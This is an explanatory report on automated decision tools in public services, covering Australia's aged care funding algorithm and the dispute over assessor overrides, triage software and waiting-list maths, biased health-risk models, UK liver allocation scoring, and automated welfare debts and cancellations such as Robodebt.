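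An assessor first interviews the person about their health and daily life and enters the answers in a digital form, the Integrated Assessment Tool. The form covers matters such as mobility, memory, depression and incontinence. The assessor can also use any of 11 clinically validated instruments where relevant.

The first algorithm then works through three layers, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). It identifies what the person can do, then how well their needs are already being met, and finally any "compounding factors" that make their care more complex than that of others with similar abilities. It then classifies the person as ineligible, eligible for a more basic home support programme, or eligible for one of eight Support at Home levels.

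Those levels run from A$10,731 a year at level 1 to A$78,106 at level 8, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. A result one level too low can cost a person between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. The second algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits for the money. One family told the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, that their mother faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite having a progressive neurological disease and extensive needs, according to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile*.

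The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the classification tool as a rules-based algorithm. An official called an assessment delegate makes the formal decision, but the delegate has to apply the criteria in the Aged Care Rules, and the department's position is that these allow only the classification the algorithm produces. The tool therefore works like the Kentucky programme that automatically released low-level arrestees, even though the paperwork looks like decision support.

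The assessor still controls the answers. Someone who knows the form well and thinks a result is wrong could go back and describe the person's needs as more severe until the level rises. There is no evidence of how often this happens, but it is a predictable risk when assessors cannot change the result but can change the answers that produce it. It would be harder to detect than an override, which leaves a record that the assessor disagreed.

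### What the department tested before it removed the choice

The department ran a three-month trial of the form from April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. It then hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to judge whether the data were good enough to build a classification system. Taylor Fry did not review the model. Some instruments had hardly any results because assessors use them only for people who meet certain criteria. Fewer than 3 percent of participants completed the depression scale or either of the incontinence scales. Few people took the memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded assessors how important the tests were.

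At that stage the department had not decided whether a person would make the final decision. It planned to test the model further and use the results to help decide how much responsibility for eligibility and funding human decision-makers would keep. Taylor Fry called the possibility of a human making the final funding decision an important consideration in its review, and it advised running such a system for a time without letting it affect anyone's funding. The review did not cover whether the model would perform well enough to do without a human decision-maker.

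In October 2025 the department cited the 22,002 assessments in talking points for calls to the organisations that carry out assessments. One expected question was how anyone could know that the algorithm would reach the right outcome once assessors could no longer use their clinical judgement. The department suggested beginning the answer by saying that the algorithm was built on data from more than 22,000 assessments. That explains where the algorithm came from, but to show that its results are right, the department would have to compare them with something else, such as the judgement of independent clinicians or how people fared on the support they received.

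According to the Hindustan Times article, in a stronger test researchers would assess a large number of people, establish what care they need, and check whether the services they received led to good outcomes. There is no public evidence that the department did this. Instead, experts used a person's answers to estimate how much support that person would need. The article also warns that each of the 11 instruments has an error rate, and that these errors compound when the tool combines the instruments.

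### From a text box to an instruction

The software has an override function that prompts the assessor for a reason, much as IPIC does for a rejection. On 31 October 2025, the day before the new programme began, the department issued a revised manual that restricted overrides. Assessors could override the outcome to recommend residential care or a short-term service, such as end-of-life care or a restorative programme. They were not to change an ongoing home support level, for example from level 3 to level 4. According to the talking points, assessors recommending ongoing home support "must" accept the outcome. The department made no exception for First Nations people, though it advised assessors to consider culturally appropriate instruments.

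The department also planned to check regularly how assessors used the function, and to raise any use outside the guidance with their employers as part of contract management. It promised a "supportive and educational approach" at first. Even so, the checks give assessors an unusual reason not to override. The department pays their employers under five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion in total, so an assessor who overrides too often could harm their employer's relationship with its main customer.

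Politicians have questioned whether the law required this. In *Senate Speech*, Scarr (2026) pointed out that rule 81-10, which the guidance relies on, doesn't mention overriding assessments. The senator, who sits on the committee that scrutinised the Rules, said nobody had told the committee that such guidance would follow. But the department's reading doesn't depend on the word "override", because the rule lists the criteria for each level, and a delegate has no legal basis for choosing level 4 if a person meets the criteria for level 3. The Ombudsman later agreed that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the tool's decisions. If that is right, rewriting the manual would not restore their discretion, and Parliament or the minister would have to change the law.

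### What the review requests can and cannot tell us

A person who disagrees with the outcome has 28 days from receiving it to request a review from the department in writing. A trained assessor could have typed a reason for refusing the result during the appointment. Instead, an older person who may be ill, and who often doesn't know how the algorithm reached its result, has to challenge it. Asking for a new assessment could also be slow. In October 2025, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days. A delegate who finds an error in the assessment can request a correction within 42 days of the decision, but disagreement with the result does not count as an error.

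The number of review requests rose to 989, from 170 the year before. Aged Care Guide gives the outcomes of 541 of them:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |

The department ruled on the substance of 224 decisions and changed 59 percent of them. That share is high, but it is not an estimate of the tool's error rate. Most people who ask for a review have a reason to think their result is too low, and the strongest cases may be the most likely to reach a ruling. A reviewer may also have changed a decision because the assessor had recorded something incorrectly or because the person's health had declined. But many people with a wrong result probably never complained, and those who received too much would not be expected to.

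The increase is also hard to interpret. It could reflect worse results, but a new programme with eight levels gives people more to dispute, and people learned from newspaper coverage that they could. Removing the override would by itself send to formal review some disagreements that assessors might otherwise have settled on the spot. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, has collected more than 150 examples of what it considers incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. These examples are good evidence that the tool fails some people but, like the increase, little evidence of how many.

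### The Ombudsman's findings

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, opened an investigation in April 2026 and published his report on 26 October. It found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. In Anderson's view, a reasonable person would lack confidence that the system was fair and consistent. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes the Ombudsman as saying that the department "did not, and may still not, understand key components of the legal framework ...".

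When describing its testing to the public, the department pointed to the 22,000 trials in 2023 and to more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that had informed changes to the classification algorithm. Anderson found that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The public information had given the impression that they concerned the current model, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*. This helps to explain why officials could cite thousands of trials while evidence at a Senate hearing indicated that the algorithm had never been trialled before its launch. The department had tested the questions on a large scale, but had not tested the final rules under conditions where nobody could overrule them.

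The department had also failed to check that all assessors held the clinical qualifications their work required. This weakens its assurance that professional judgement still enters the process through the answers. If the interview is the only step that involves human judgement, the interviewer's skill matters more than it did when a second person could correct the result.

Anderson also checked whether the department had followed two recommendations on automated decisions from the Royal Commission into Robodebt, and found that it had complied with neither, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Robodebt was an earlier scheme in which the government used an automated system to calculate welfare debts, many of them wrongly. The commission recommended that agencies give people a way to seek review, explain the process in plain language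 and publish their business rules and algorithms. It also recommended that a body monitor and audit automated decisions.

The report warns that without more transparency the tool is a "technological black box". In an October 2025 email about the commission's first recommendation, a departmental official said that outside experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". The two statements are compatible. The algorithm consists of rules and equations that an expert could follow, but the Rules set out only the first two layers and omit the regression equations (statistical formulas) behind the compounding factors, so an outsider could not work through a case from start to finish. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the Ombudsman's report. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not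 yet clear whether experts could use it to reproduce a person's result.

The Ombudsman showed that the department lacked good evidence that the tool worked and had removed the main safeguard in case it didn't. That is a serious finding about how the department ran the system, but the tool's accuracy remains unknown. The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often people received a wrong one, though some news coverage presents the report as proof that many outcomes were inappropriate.

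### The case for not allowing overrides

The department argues that aged care funding is limited and that a standard method shares it consistently and fairly. People with similar needs should receive the same amount, whichever assessor visits them. This argument deserves more weight than the critics usually give it, because when assessors can change levels freely, a person's support depends partly on how generous their assessor is, and perhaps on how well their family argues.

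Assessors' incentives strengthen the argument. An assessor meets one person in need but doesn't have to find the money to raise that person's level of support. On 30 June 2026, more than 390,000 people had ongoing packages and over 106,000 were waiting for their approved level of support. If assessors moved many people up a level, others could wait longer. Assessors and the government may well disagree about which mistakes are worse, as Kentucky's judges and legislature did, so some pressure to follow the tool could bring decisions closer to what the government intends.

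But consistency only means that similar cases get similar results. If the algorithm gives too little weight to dementia, it will underfund everyone with dementia. The Hindustan Times article says the algorithm could underestimate cognitive, safety and complex care needs, though it gives no figures. Overrides would help reveal such a problem, because a cluster of them among people with the same condition would show the department where to look. Under the current instruction, the department has much less record of assessors' disagreement.

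The scarcity argument also has a weakness. An MP told Parliament that the government had spent A$1.4 billion less than budgeted in the last financial year, and that the sector could have served another 30,000 people, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, blamed the underspending on providers' limited capacity. If Rae is right, places are scarce despite the unspent money. Either way, a shortage justifies controlling how many people move up a level, but the department could do that without a complete ban on overrides. It could, for instance, require a second clinician's approval or audit the assessors who override most often.

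### Attempts to restore the override

On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let assessors depart from the algorithm, although the governing Labor party opposed it. Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on aged care, introduced the bill, and the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock co-sponsored it. According to HelloCare (2026), it would also require notices to explain how the tool had been used and allow people assessed since November 2025 to seek a new assessment. The bill has not become law because it must also pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority.

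As Aged Care Insite describes it, the bill would let assessors overturn a result when they believe the tool has underestimated a person's needs or priority, so overrides could only raise a result. This is understandable, since nobody is campaigning for frail people to receive less. But it would tend to raise costs and would not correct results that are too high. It also makes the department's worry about drift harder to dismiss.

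*Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that, on the day of the Senate vote, Rae said the government would introduce its own solution, human oversight for disputed decisions. Assessors would be able to refer a result they thought was wrong to the department. The government gave more details on 16 October and expects this referral route to open in January 2027, for exceptional circumstances.

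This would replace a legal bar on departing from the software's result with a difficult process for doing so. The assessor would have to decide that a case was exceptional, argue for it and wait for a decision from someone in the department who had never met the person. Anderson doubted that this would be enough. The Ombudsman's own proposal, one of ten recommendations, was a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department "noted" that recommendation, which does not commit it to act, and pointed to its narrower process for complex cases.

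A Senate committee sided with the Ombudsman in November. Its interim report on Support at Home made 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms during the assessment. A correction at that point takes the assessor a few minutes and does the older person no harm, whereas a later referral could leave them with too little support while they wait. The latest development is the news coverage of the report on 26 November, including Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). The government has also commissioned an independent review of the funding and priority algorithms and expects to publish it in the first half of 2027, by which time assessors will have worked without an override for well over a year.

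## Patient triage and the order of a waiting list

The Australian algorithm that sets a person's priority category affects how long they wait for support, but doesn't refuse it to anyone. Hospitals, GP practices and transplant services use software in a similar way. Everyone stays on the list, and the software influences who is seen or treated first. Nobody has to sign a refusal, so a patient who waits too long may never learn that there was a decision to question.

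### From symptoms to a place in the queue

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine-learning tool that helps emergency nurses *triage* patients, or sort them by urgency. When a patient arrives, the tool takes their age, sex, main complaint, existing medical problems, means of arrival and vital signs such as heart rate. It estimates three probabilities: that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care, that they will need emergency surgery, and that the hospital will admit them. If either of the first two passes a cut-off, the tool recommends level 1 or 2, the most urgent levels. Otherwise the probability of admission guides the choice between levels 3, 4 and 5. The recommendation appears on the nurse's screen within seconds, with a short explanation, and the nurse can choose a different level.

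Staff see patients at levels 1 and 2 first. They commonly send those at levels 4 and 5 to a fast-track area for quick treatment, often without a bed. Patients at level 3 usually join the ordinary queue and wait longer, so someone with a sprained ankle can go home before a sicker person with unexplained stomach pain has seen a doctor.

After three American emergency departments introduced the tool, the share of visits at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9 to 35.4 percent, and the share at level 3 fell from 48.8 to 39.7 percent. The median visit length fell from 311 to 292 minutes. Levin and colleagues attribute about 16 of those 19 minutes to the tool, but they compared the same departments before and after the change, and several of them work for Danaher, the company behind the tool. Shorter visits also don't show that the new levels were correct.

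### What one label does to the wait

Suppose a single clinician is busy 90 percent of the time, spending 30 percent of the time on urgent patients and 60 percent on routine ones. Let one unit be the average time a new arrival waits for the clinician to finish with the current patient, counting zero if there is none.

If the clinician sees patients in order of arrival, a new patient waits that one unit plus the time needed to treat everyone already in the queue. In a steady queue, that treatment time equals the load multiplied by the average wait, *W*. So *W* = 1 + 0.9*W*, which gives an average wait of 10 units.

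Now suppose urgent patients go first. An urgent patient waits only for the person in the room and the urgent patients already queueing, so *W*₁ = 1 + 0.3*W*₁, or about 1.4 units. A routine patient waits for the person in the room, for everyone of both kinds already in the queue, and for every urgent patient who arrives later and goes in front:

*W*₂ = 1 + 0.3*W*₁ + 0.6*W*₂ + 0.3*W*₂

This gives the routine patient a wait of about 14.3 units. If one unit is ten minutes, the urgent patient waits 14 minutes and the routine patient nearly two and a half hours. Two people with identical symptoms would face this tenfold difference if the software labelled one urgent and the other routine.

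Virtamo, in *Priority queues*, a set of lecture notes, derives the general formula. Here *R* is the unit above, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the shares of the clinician's time that urgent and routine patients take:

*W*₁ = *R* / (1 − ρ₁)

*W*₂ = *R* / ((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ₁ − ρ₂))

The routine wait equals the urgent wait divided by (1 − total load), whatever the mix of patients. At 50 percent load, a routine patient waits twice as long as an urgent one. At 95 percent, the routine patient waits twenty times as long. A wrong label therefore does much more harm when the service is crowded.

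When a department sees urgent patients first, others must wait longer, because the clinicians have no more time than before. *Queue with priorities*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, gives the general rule, Kleinrock's conservation law, under which the average wait, weighted by each group's share of the work, stays the same however the service orders its queue. A department can still lower the average wait per patient by treating quick cases first, as a fast-track area does, because several people then wait less for each person who waits longer.

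The table shows what happens if the software calls more patients urgent while the load stays at 90 percent.

| Share of work labelled urgent | Urgent wait | Routine wait |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.4 | 14.3 |
| Half | 1.8 | 18.2 |
| Two thirds | 2.5 | 25.0 |

Both groups wait longer in each successive row, even though the overall average is still 10. Only patients who move from routine to urgent wait less. Misclassifying urgent patients as routine affects fewer people but harms each of them more. If the software does this to one in ten urgent patients, the average wait for all patients who are really urgent rises from 1.4 to 2.6 units, and the misclassified patients account for more than half of that 2.6.

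The formula assumes that patients arrive at random at a steady rate, that the clinician finishes with one before starting another, and that patients with the same label are seen in order of arrival. It also assumes that nobody gives up and leaves, and that waiting doesn't make anyone sicker. With several clinicians the waits are shorter, but course notes from the Technion imply the same ratio between the two groups if all patients take equally long to see on average. Real services break most of these assumptions. For example, when demand exceeds capacity, the routine wait keeps growing instead of settling at an average. The tenfold figure illustrates how sensitive waits are to a label and is not a forecast for a particular hospital.

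### How often the category is wrong

*Under-triage* means rating a patient's case as less urgent than it is, and *over-triage* means rating it as more urgent. Both are becoming more important in English general practice as online requests increase. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) reports that patients submitted 8.3 million of these requests in October 2025, up from 2.7 million two years earlier. According to the trial registry ISRCTN, about 1,000 practices use an online system called PATCHS, whose makers offer an AI feature that alerts patients and staff when a request may describe an emergency.

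NHS England is also expanding a tool in its app that asks patients about their symptoms and directs them to a GP, a pharmacy, an emergency department or self-care. NHS England plans for the tool to reach 200,000 patients within a year and all app users by April 2028, according to Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool*. In a pilot at one Sussex practice, the number of patients waiting on the phone fell by 29 percent. When Pulse reported this in July 2026, NHS England had not published how many patients used the tool or whether the calls had become online requests. The phone figure also doesn't measure whether the tool sent people to the right place.

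The best current summary of safety is a systematic review from October 2026 by Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*. They looked for prospective studies with real patients and found only four. All four tested tools that follow fixed rules or decision trees, because no study of a machine-learning or generative system met the criteria. Three compared the software with a nurse or doctor:

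| Tool | Compared with | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish online symptom checker | Nurse | 17.2% of 877 | 29% of 877 |
| Canadian waiting-room tablet | Doctor | 2% of 581 | 27% of 281 emergency patients |
| Dutch smartphone app | Telephone nurse | 11% of 126 | 8% of 126 |

These rates aren't comparable because the studies counted under-triage differently. The Canadian researchers counted it only when the tool missed an urgent problem that could have led to harm, which helps explain their low figure. The Finnish researchers counted every case in which the tool chose a lower category than the nurse did, but called only 2.4 percent of results unsafe. They reviewed those 21 cases individually and found that safety had not been compromised in any of them. In the fourth study, an American Covid-19 tool missed two of the 16 people who went to an emergency department within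 48 hours.

Alamoudi and colleagues pooled the three studies in the table and estimated that 91 percent of patients received safe triage, with a range of uncertainty from 32 to 99.5 percent. An estimate this uncertain is almost useless to an agency choosing a tool. None of the studies checked whether errors were more common among particular ages, sexes or ethnic groups, although some had collected the data to do so.

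Triage without AI also often goes wrong. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)*, a research protocol, cites error rates of 14.5 to 33 percent in emergency departments that use established triage scales. This weakens the usual test of triage software, which compares its decisions with a nurse's, because the nurse may be wrong when the two disagree. Following patients to see who became seriously ill would be a better test.

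There is much less evidence on how often staff change the software's category. In the Finnish study, the nurse and the software chose exactly the same category for only 54 percent of patients. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* reports 76 to 92 percent agreement between AI and expert nurses in Canadian and Australian studies. But agreement between two assessments doesn't show how often nurses would override the software's answer after seeing it. Physician's Weekly describes a Canadian emergency department where nurses "occasionally" revised the computer's score. A planned PATCHS study, *Improving the accuracy of artificial intelligence triage in primary care*, aims to measure how often practice staff and patients agree with the AI's predictions in ordinary use.

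In American veterans' care, patients who phone with a health problem first speak to a nurse, who follows standard protocols with decision-support software. Some then have a virtual visit with a doctor or other senior clinician. *Reducing Nonemergent Visits to the Emergency Department* (Sommers-Olson, Christianson and colleagues, 2023) found that the senior clinicians referred 38 percent fewer calls to an emergency department than the nurses had. The protocols may well be cautious by design, because a nurse on the phone can't examine anyone. The lower referral rate is an improvement only if the veterans who stayed at home were safe there.

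### How the choice of prediction sets the order

Even a tool that predicts accurately can put the wrong people first if it predicts the wrong thing. American health systems, for example, used an algorithm to choose patients for extra help with complex needs. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Because Black patients had less access to care, health systems spent less on them than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm predicted lower costs for them and ranked them lower.

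In a simulation, correcting this disparity raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The algorithm could have predicted spending perfectly and still produced the same bias, so an official who checked its predictions against later bills would not have detected the problem.

Since 2017, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has used a model called REACH VET to identify veterans at high risk of suicide. It flags about 6,700 a month for extra help, according to The Markup's *VA uses a suicide prevention algorithm to decide who gets extra help* (2024). The model predicted the right outcome, but an investigation by The Fuller Project, a news organisation, found that its first version prioritised white men and ignored sexual violence, which affects far more women than men. The suicide rate among women veterans rose by 24 percent between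 2020 and 2021, nearly four times the increase among men, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025).

In 2025 the VA introduced a new version that includes military sexual trauma and violence by a partner, and leaves out race and ethnicity. Its developers used records from more than 7 million veterans and 650 predictors, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*. Leaving out race doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because some of those predictors describe the area where a veteran lives, which may correlate with race.

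A better ranking also can't help people below the cut-off. The VA's programme flags 6,700 people out of 7 million, or about one in a thousand. The VA says the programme significantly reduces suicide attempts among flagged veterans over the next six months. But most veterans who die by suicide were never in the highest-risk group (*Characterizing veteran suicide decedents that were not classified as high suicide risk*, 2024). Veterans outside that group may each have a fairly low risk, but there are so many more of them that they account for most of the deaths.

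### The UK's liver allocation score

At the end of March 2025, 781 people were on the UK's liver transplant list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation. Until 2018, it offered livers to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre gave priority to its patients with the greatest need. Since March 2018, it has ranked patients nationally for most livers from donors who die after brain death. For most patients, the ranking depends on a Transplant Benefit Score, which is the difference between their estimated five-year survival with and without a transplant. The score also depends on the donor, so the order changes with every liver, according to the British Liver Trust.

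In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe how statisticians modelled survival on the waiting list and survival after a transplant, then simulated who would have received livers using each model alone and both combined. Ranking by risk of death on the list puts the sickest patients first, even if some would die soon after surgery, while ranking by survival after surgery favours people who would do well, including some who could safely wait. The benefit score is meant to avoid both problems by subtracting a patient's estimated survival on the list from their estimated survival after a transplant.

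The main complaint is that the score disadvantages younger patients, and its five-year limit can have that effect. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 4 of the next 5 years without a transplant and 4.8 with one, a gain of 0.8 years. A 62-year-old would live 2 years without it and 4.2 with it, a gain of 2.2 years, so the older patient gets the liver. Over a lifetime, the younger patient might gain 27 years and the older one 10, but the score excludes any gain after year five.

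Primary sclerosing cholangitis is a liver disease that doctors typically diagnose in a patient's twenties or thirties. PSC Support, a charity for people with the disease, says in *NLOS* that these patients commonly report longer waits, and that the official review linked this to how the score weights age. In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient groups also said the weight of each factor was unclear and asked for independent experts to review the algorithm.

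A serious reply is that younger patients lost an advantage they had under the old system. Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) note in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* that the scheme redirected livers from younger to older patients, but also that death rates became equal across ages and short-term deaths on the list fell. The scheme's stated aims, in NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, are to increase the years of life gained from transplants and to reduce deaths on the waiting list. These aims can conflict, and data cannot settle how many future years for one patient justify a greater risk of death for another now. Still, if the aim is to maximise years of life, a five-year limit is hard to defend, since it leaves out most of the years a young patient stands to gain.

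Later monitoring is less clearly favourable. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, 6 to 12 percent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, depending on the year they joined. The range before the scheme was 10 to 11 percent. One-year survival after a transplant did not change significantly.

The same review shows how much people still shape the order. Doctors can decline a liver offered to the patient at the top of the list, and the median number of offers to named patients was two per donor liver. One patient received 34 offers. In May 2023, the service stopped counting whether a patient was already in hospital, although that factor was significant in the statistical model. Patients with certain rarer conditions aren't ranked by the benefit score. Instead, the system randomly assigns them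 about 10 percent of the livers that reach the non-emergency stage.

A software update can also change the order by accident. In September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes introduced an untested change to the liver scheme. For eight days, this affected how many patients appeared in the liver scheme's rankings.

Doctors have more freedom with livers from donors who die when their heart stops, because NHS Blood and Transplant offers these to centres instead of named patients. PSC Support calls this route a lifeline for some of its members and wants it to continue until a fairer national score is in place. It also supports the review's proposals for an appeals process, a calculator for working out a priority score, and a ban on using age without adjustment. It says changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not taken effect.

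The review finished in 2025, and the scheme moved to implementation under Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford, according to Manas (2025) in *Medical Director Bulletin*. Rowe co-wrote the study by Attia and colleagues, and Doug Thorburn, whom Manas thanks for the review, co-wrote the paper by Allen and colleagues, so both sides of the argument have had a part in the redesign. There is no public sign yet that a new score has replaced the old one.

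### A default order for palliative care

Software can also add patients to a queue they might not otherwise have joined. *Palliative care* specialists relieve symptoms and help seriously ill people plan their treatment, but a hospital patient usually sees one only if a doctor asks for a consultation. In *Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients*, Courtright, Madden and colleagues (2024) tested having the electronic record order the consultation automatically unless a doctor opts out. The trial covered patients aged 65 or over with advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure in 11 American hospitals, which adopted the default at different times in random order.

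With the default, 43.9 percent of patients had a consultation, compared with 16.6 percent under usual care, and the consultations happened sooner, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The 27-percentage-point increase happens to match the average effect of a yes-or-no default in the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues. The consultation result is stronger evidence for this report because professionals were making decisions about other people.

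The average hospital stay was 4.9 days with the default and 5 days without it, a difference that was not significant. Penn LDI may be right that the default improves end-of-life care, but the higher consultation rate shows only that more patients saw a specialist and doesn't by itself show that they suffered less. More than half of the patients with a default order still had no consultation. The trial did not require hospitals to hire more palliative care staff, so some patients may have gone home before a specialist could see them, and doctors may have cancelled the orders for others.

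It is also possible that doctors mainly needed a reminder. *A Pragmatic Trial of an Active Choice Nudge*, a follow-up trial with a planned 16,000 patients, removes the default and asks clinicians to choose between providing palliative care themselves, calling a specialist and deferring the decision. It was due to finish in June 2026. If an active choice raises consultations by about as much as the default did, hospitals could get most of the benefit without ordering anything on a doctor's behalf.

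## Defaults that apply when a claimant does nothing

Many people who receive benefits must act by a certain date, or the agency stops paying them or bills them for money it has already paid. This default is harsher than having a hospital's software order a palliative care consultation, which a doctor can cancel with little harm if the patient doesn't need it.

Usually, software first compares claims with other records, such as tax data, or gives them risk scores, and flags some of them. The agency then sends each flagged claimant a letter with a deadline. If the claimant doesn't reply in time, the agency acts as if the flag were correct. Only the claimant can prevent this, and a claimant who never opened the letter doesn't know a reply is needed.

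A claimant's silence is poor evidence because it has many possible causes. The person may have moved, fallen ill, misunderstood the letter, or found a job and lost interest in the benefit. Claimants may also lack the documents they need to respond. An agency may have a tax record on file, for example, while a former employer has the payslips that would explain it. If the claimant has to find the payslips, the agency can win the dispute simply because they are hard to get.

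### How Robodebt turned annual income into a debt

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Under Robodebt, which began in 2015, the welfare department compared annual income figures from the tax office with what people had reported, according to LSJ, a law journal. If the two differed, it sent the person a letter.

The letter required the person to go online and explain the difference. According to the official account reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, if the person didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or agreed with the tax figure, the system spread the income evenly over a period, often the employment dates the employer had given. Wherever the average exceeded what the person could earn before their benefit fell, the system recorded an overpayment, and the department claimed the total as a debt.

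Take someone who earned $13,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second. They claimed a benefit only while out of work, and truthfully reported no income. Suppose the benefit pays $700 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. (These rates are simplified.) If the employer's record covers the whole year, averaging gives this result:

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
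|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $1,000 | $0 |
| Averaged income | $500 | $500 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | $700 |
| Benefit due on actual income | None claimed | $700 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | None claimed | $500 |

The system finds an overpayment of $200 in each of the last 13 fortnights and produces a debt of $2,600, although the person owes nothing. Even if they had correctly confirmed online that they earned $13,000 that year, they could still have received the bill. If the employer's record had shown the correct six months, the average would have been $1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and there would have been no false debt.

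Averaging works only for people with steady earnings. People without standard full-time hours were unlikely to have them, according to an article in The Conversation by an expert who wrote a report for the Royal Commission. Students were especially exposed, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

To avoid the debt, a person had to produce evidence of their fortnightly earnings, sometimes from years earlier. LSJ quotes the criticism that this shifted the burden of proof from the welfare agency to the recipient. The department could have asked employers for the fortnightly figures. That would have taken more staff time, but the department was the one claiming the debt.

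### What Robodebt cost

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) gives a smaller figure, more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, because it counts only the money the government recovered. The Federal Court ruled against the scheme in 2019, and the government agreed to an A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020.

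*Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* reports that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. But the government kept relying on income averaging alone for almost three more years, and later reduced every debt that used averaging to zero.

The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in barnoldlaw, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). It also found that removing people from the process was a key factor in the harm. An official dividing each income by hand and signing each debt would have had many more chances to notice that the person hadn't been working. The commission's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that the welfare agency design its processes around the people they serve.

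### A change in the law that never reached the software

Australia's next failure involved people who had to look for work to receive their benefit. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, private employment services set them tasks, such as attending appointments, and record each one they miss. Someone who repeatedly misses tasks can enter a "penalty zone". There, the first task missed without a reasonable excuse costs a week's payment and the second costs two weeks' payment. After the third, the person loses the benefit, has to reapply and goes four weeks without payment.

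Until April 2022, the law required the government to impose the penalty if the person had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed the law's "must" to "may", so an official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, had to decide whether there was an excuse and, if there wasn't, whether cancellation was appropriate. The explanatory notes to the bill gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later that day.

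The software still handled only the first decision. As soon as an official recorded that there was no excuse, the software cancelled the payment, without any official considering the second question. This went on until July 2024 and affected 964 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which runs the framework, thought the amendment merely described what officials already did. Its policy staff assumed its lawyers knew how the software worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and said a meeting was "critically important", but accepted DEWR's assurance that nothing would change. The agencies' quality checks couldn't find the mistake because they were based on the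 assumption that the automated step was lawful.

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else. DEWR received draft advice in March 2024 and paused the cancellations that July. The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found the cancellations contrary to law and the delay unacceptable. DEWR had also failed to establish a Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards Parliament had required in 2022. DEWR accepted all seven of the Ombudsman's recommendations, and Services Australia accepted the five that concerned it.

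Some of the 964 people might have lost their payments even if an official had considered their circumstances, so the number doesn't measure how many cancellations were undeserved. The cancellations disproportionately affected First Nations people, who made up 46 percent of those affected but about 16 percent of people using the employment service.

### Silence in the compensation process

DEWR then recommended compensation for 603 people based on its own records, without asking them for anything. It invited the other 361 to send more information, and only 54 did. DEWR recommended payment for 37 of those 54, and for 11 more people after rechecking its records, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). By December 2025, 313 people still had no recommendation, and most of them had never replied.

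More than two-thirds of the people who replied succeeded, which suggests that many of those who didn't reply also had something to gain by doing so, although the people who replied may have had the strongest cases. Anderson found the process unfair because it asked people to reconstruct losses from up to three years earlier, even though the agencies had caused the problem. The first letter didn't even say when the cancellation had happened.

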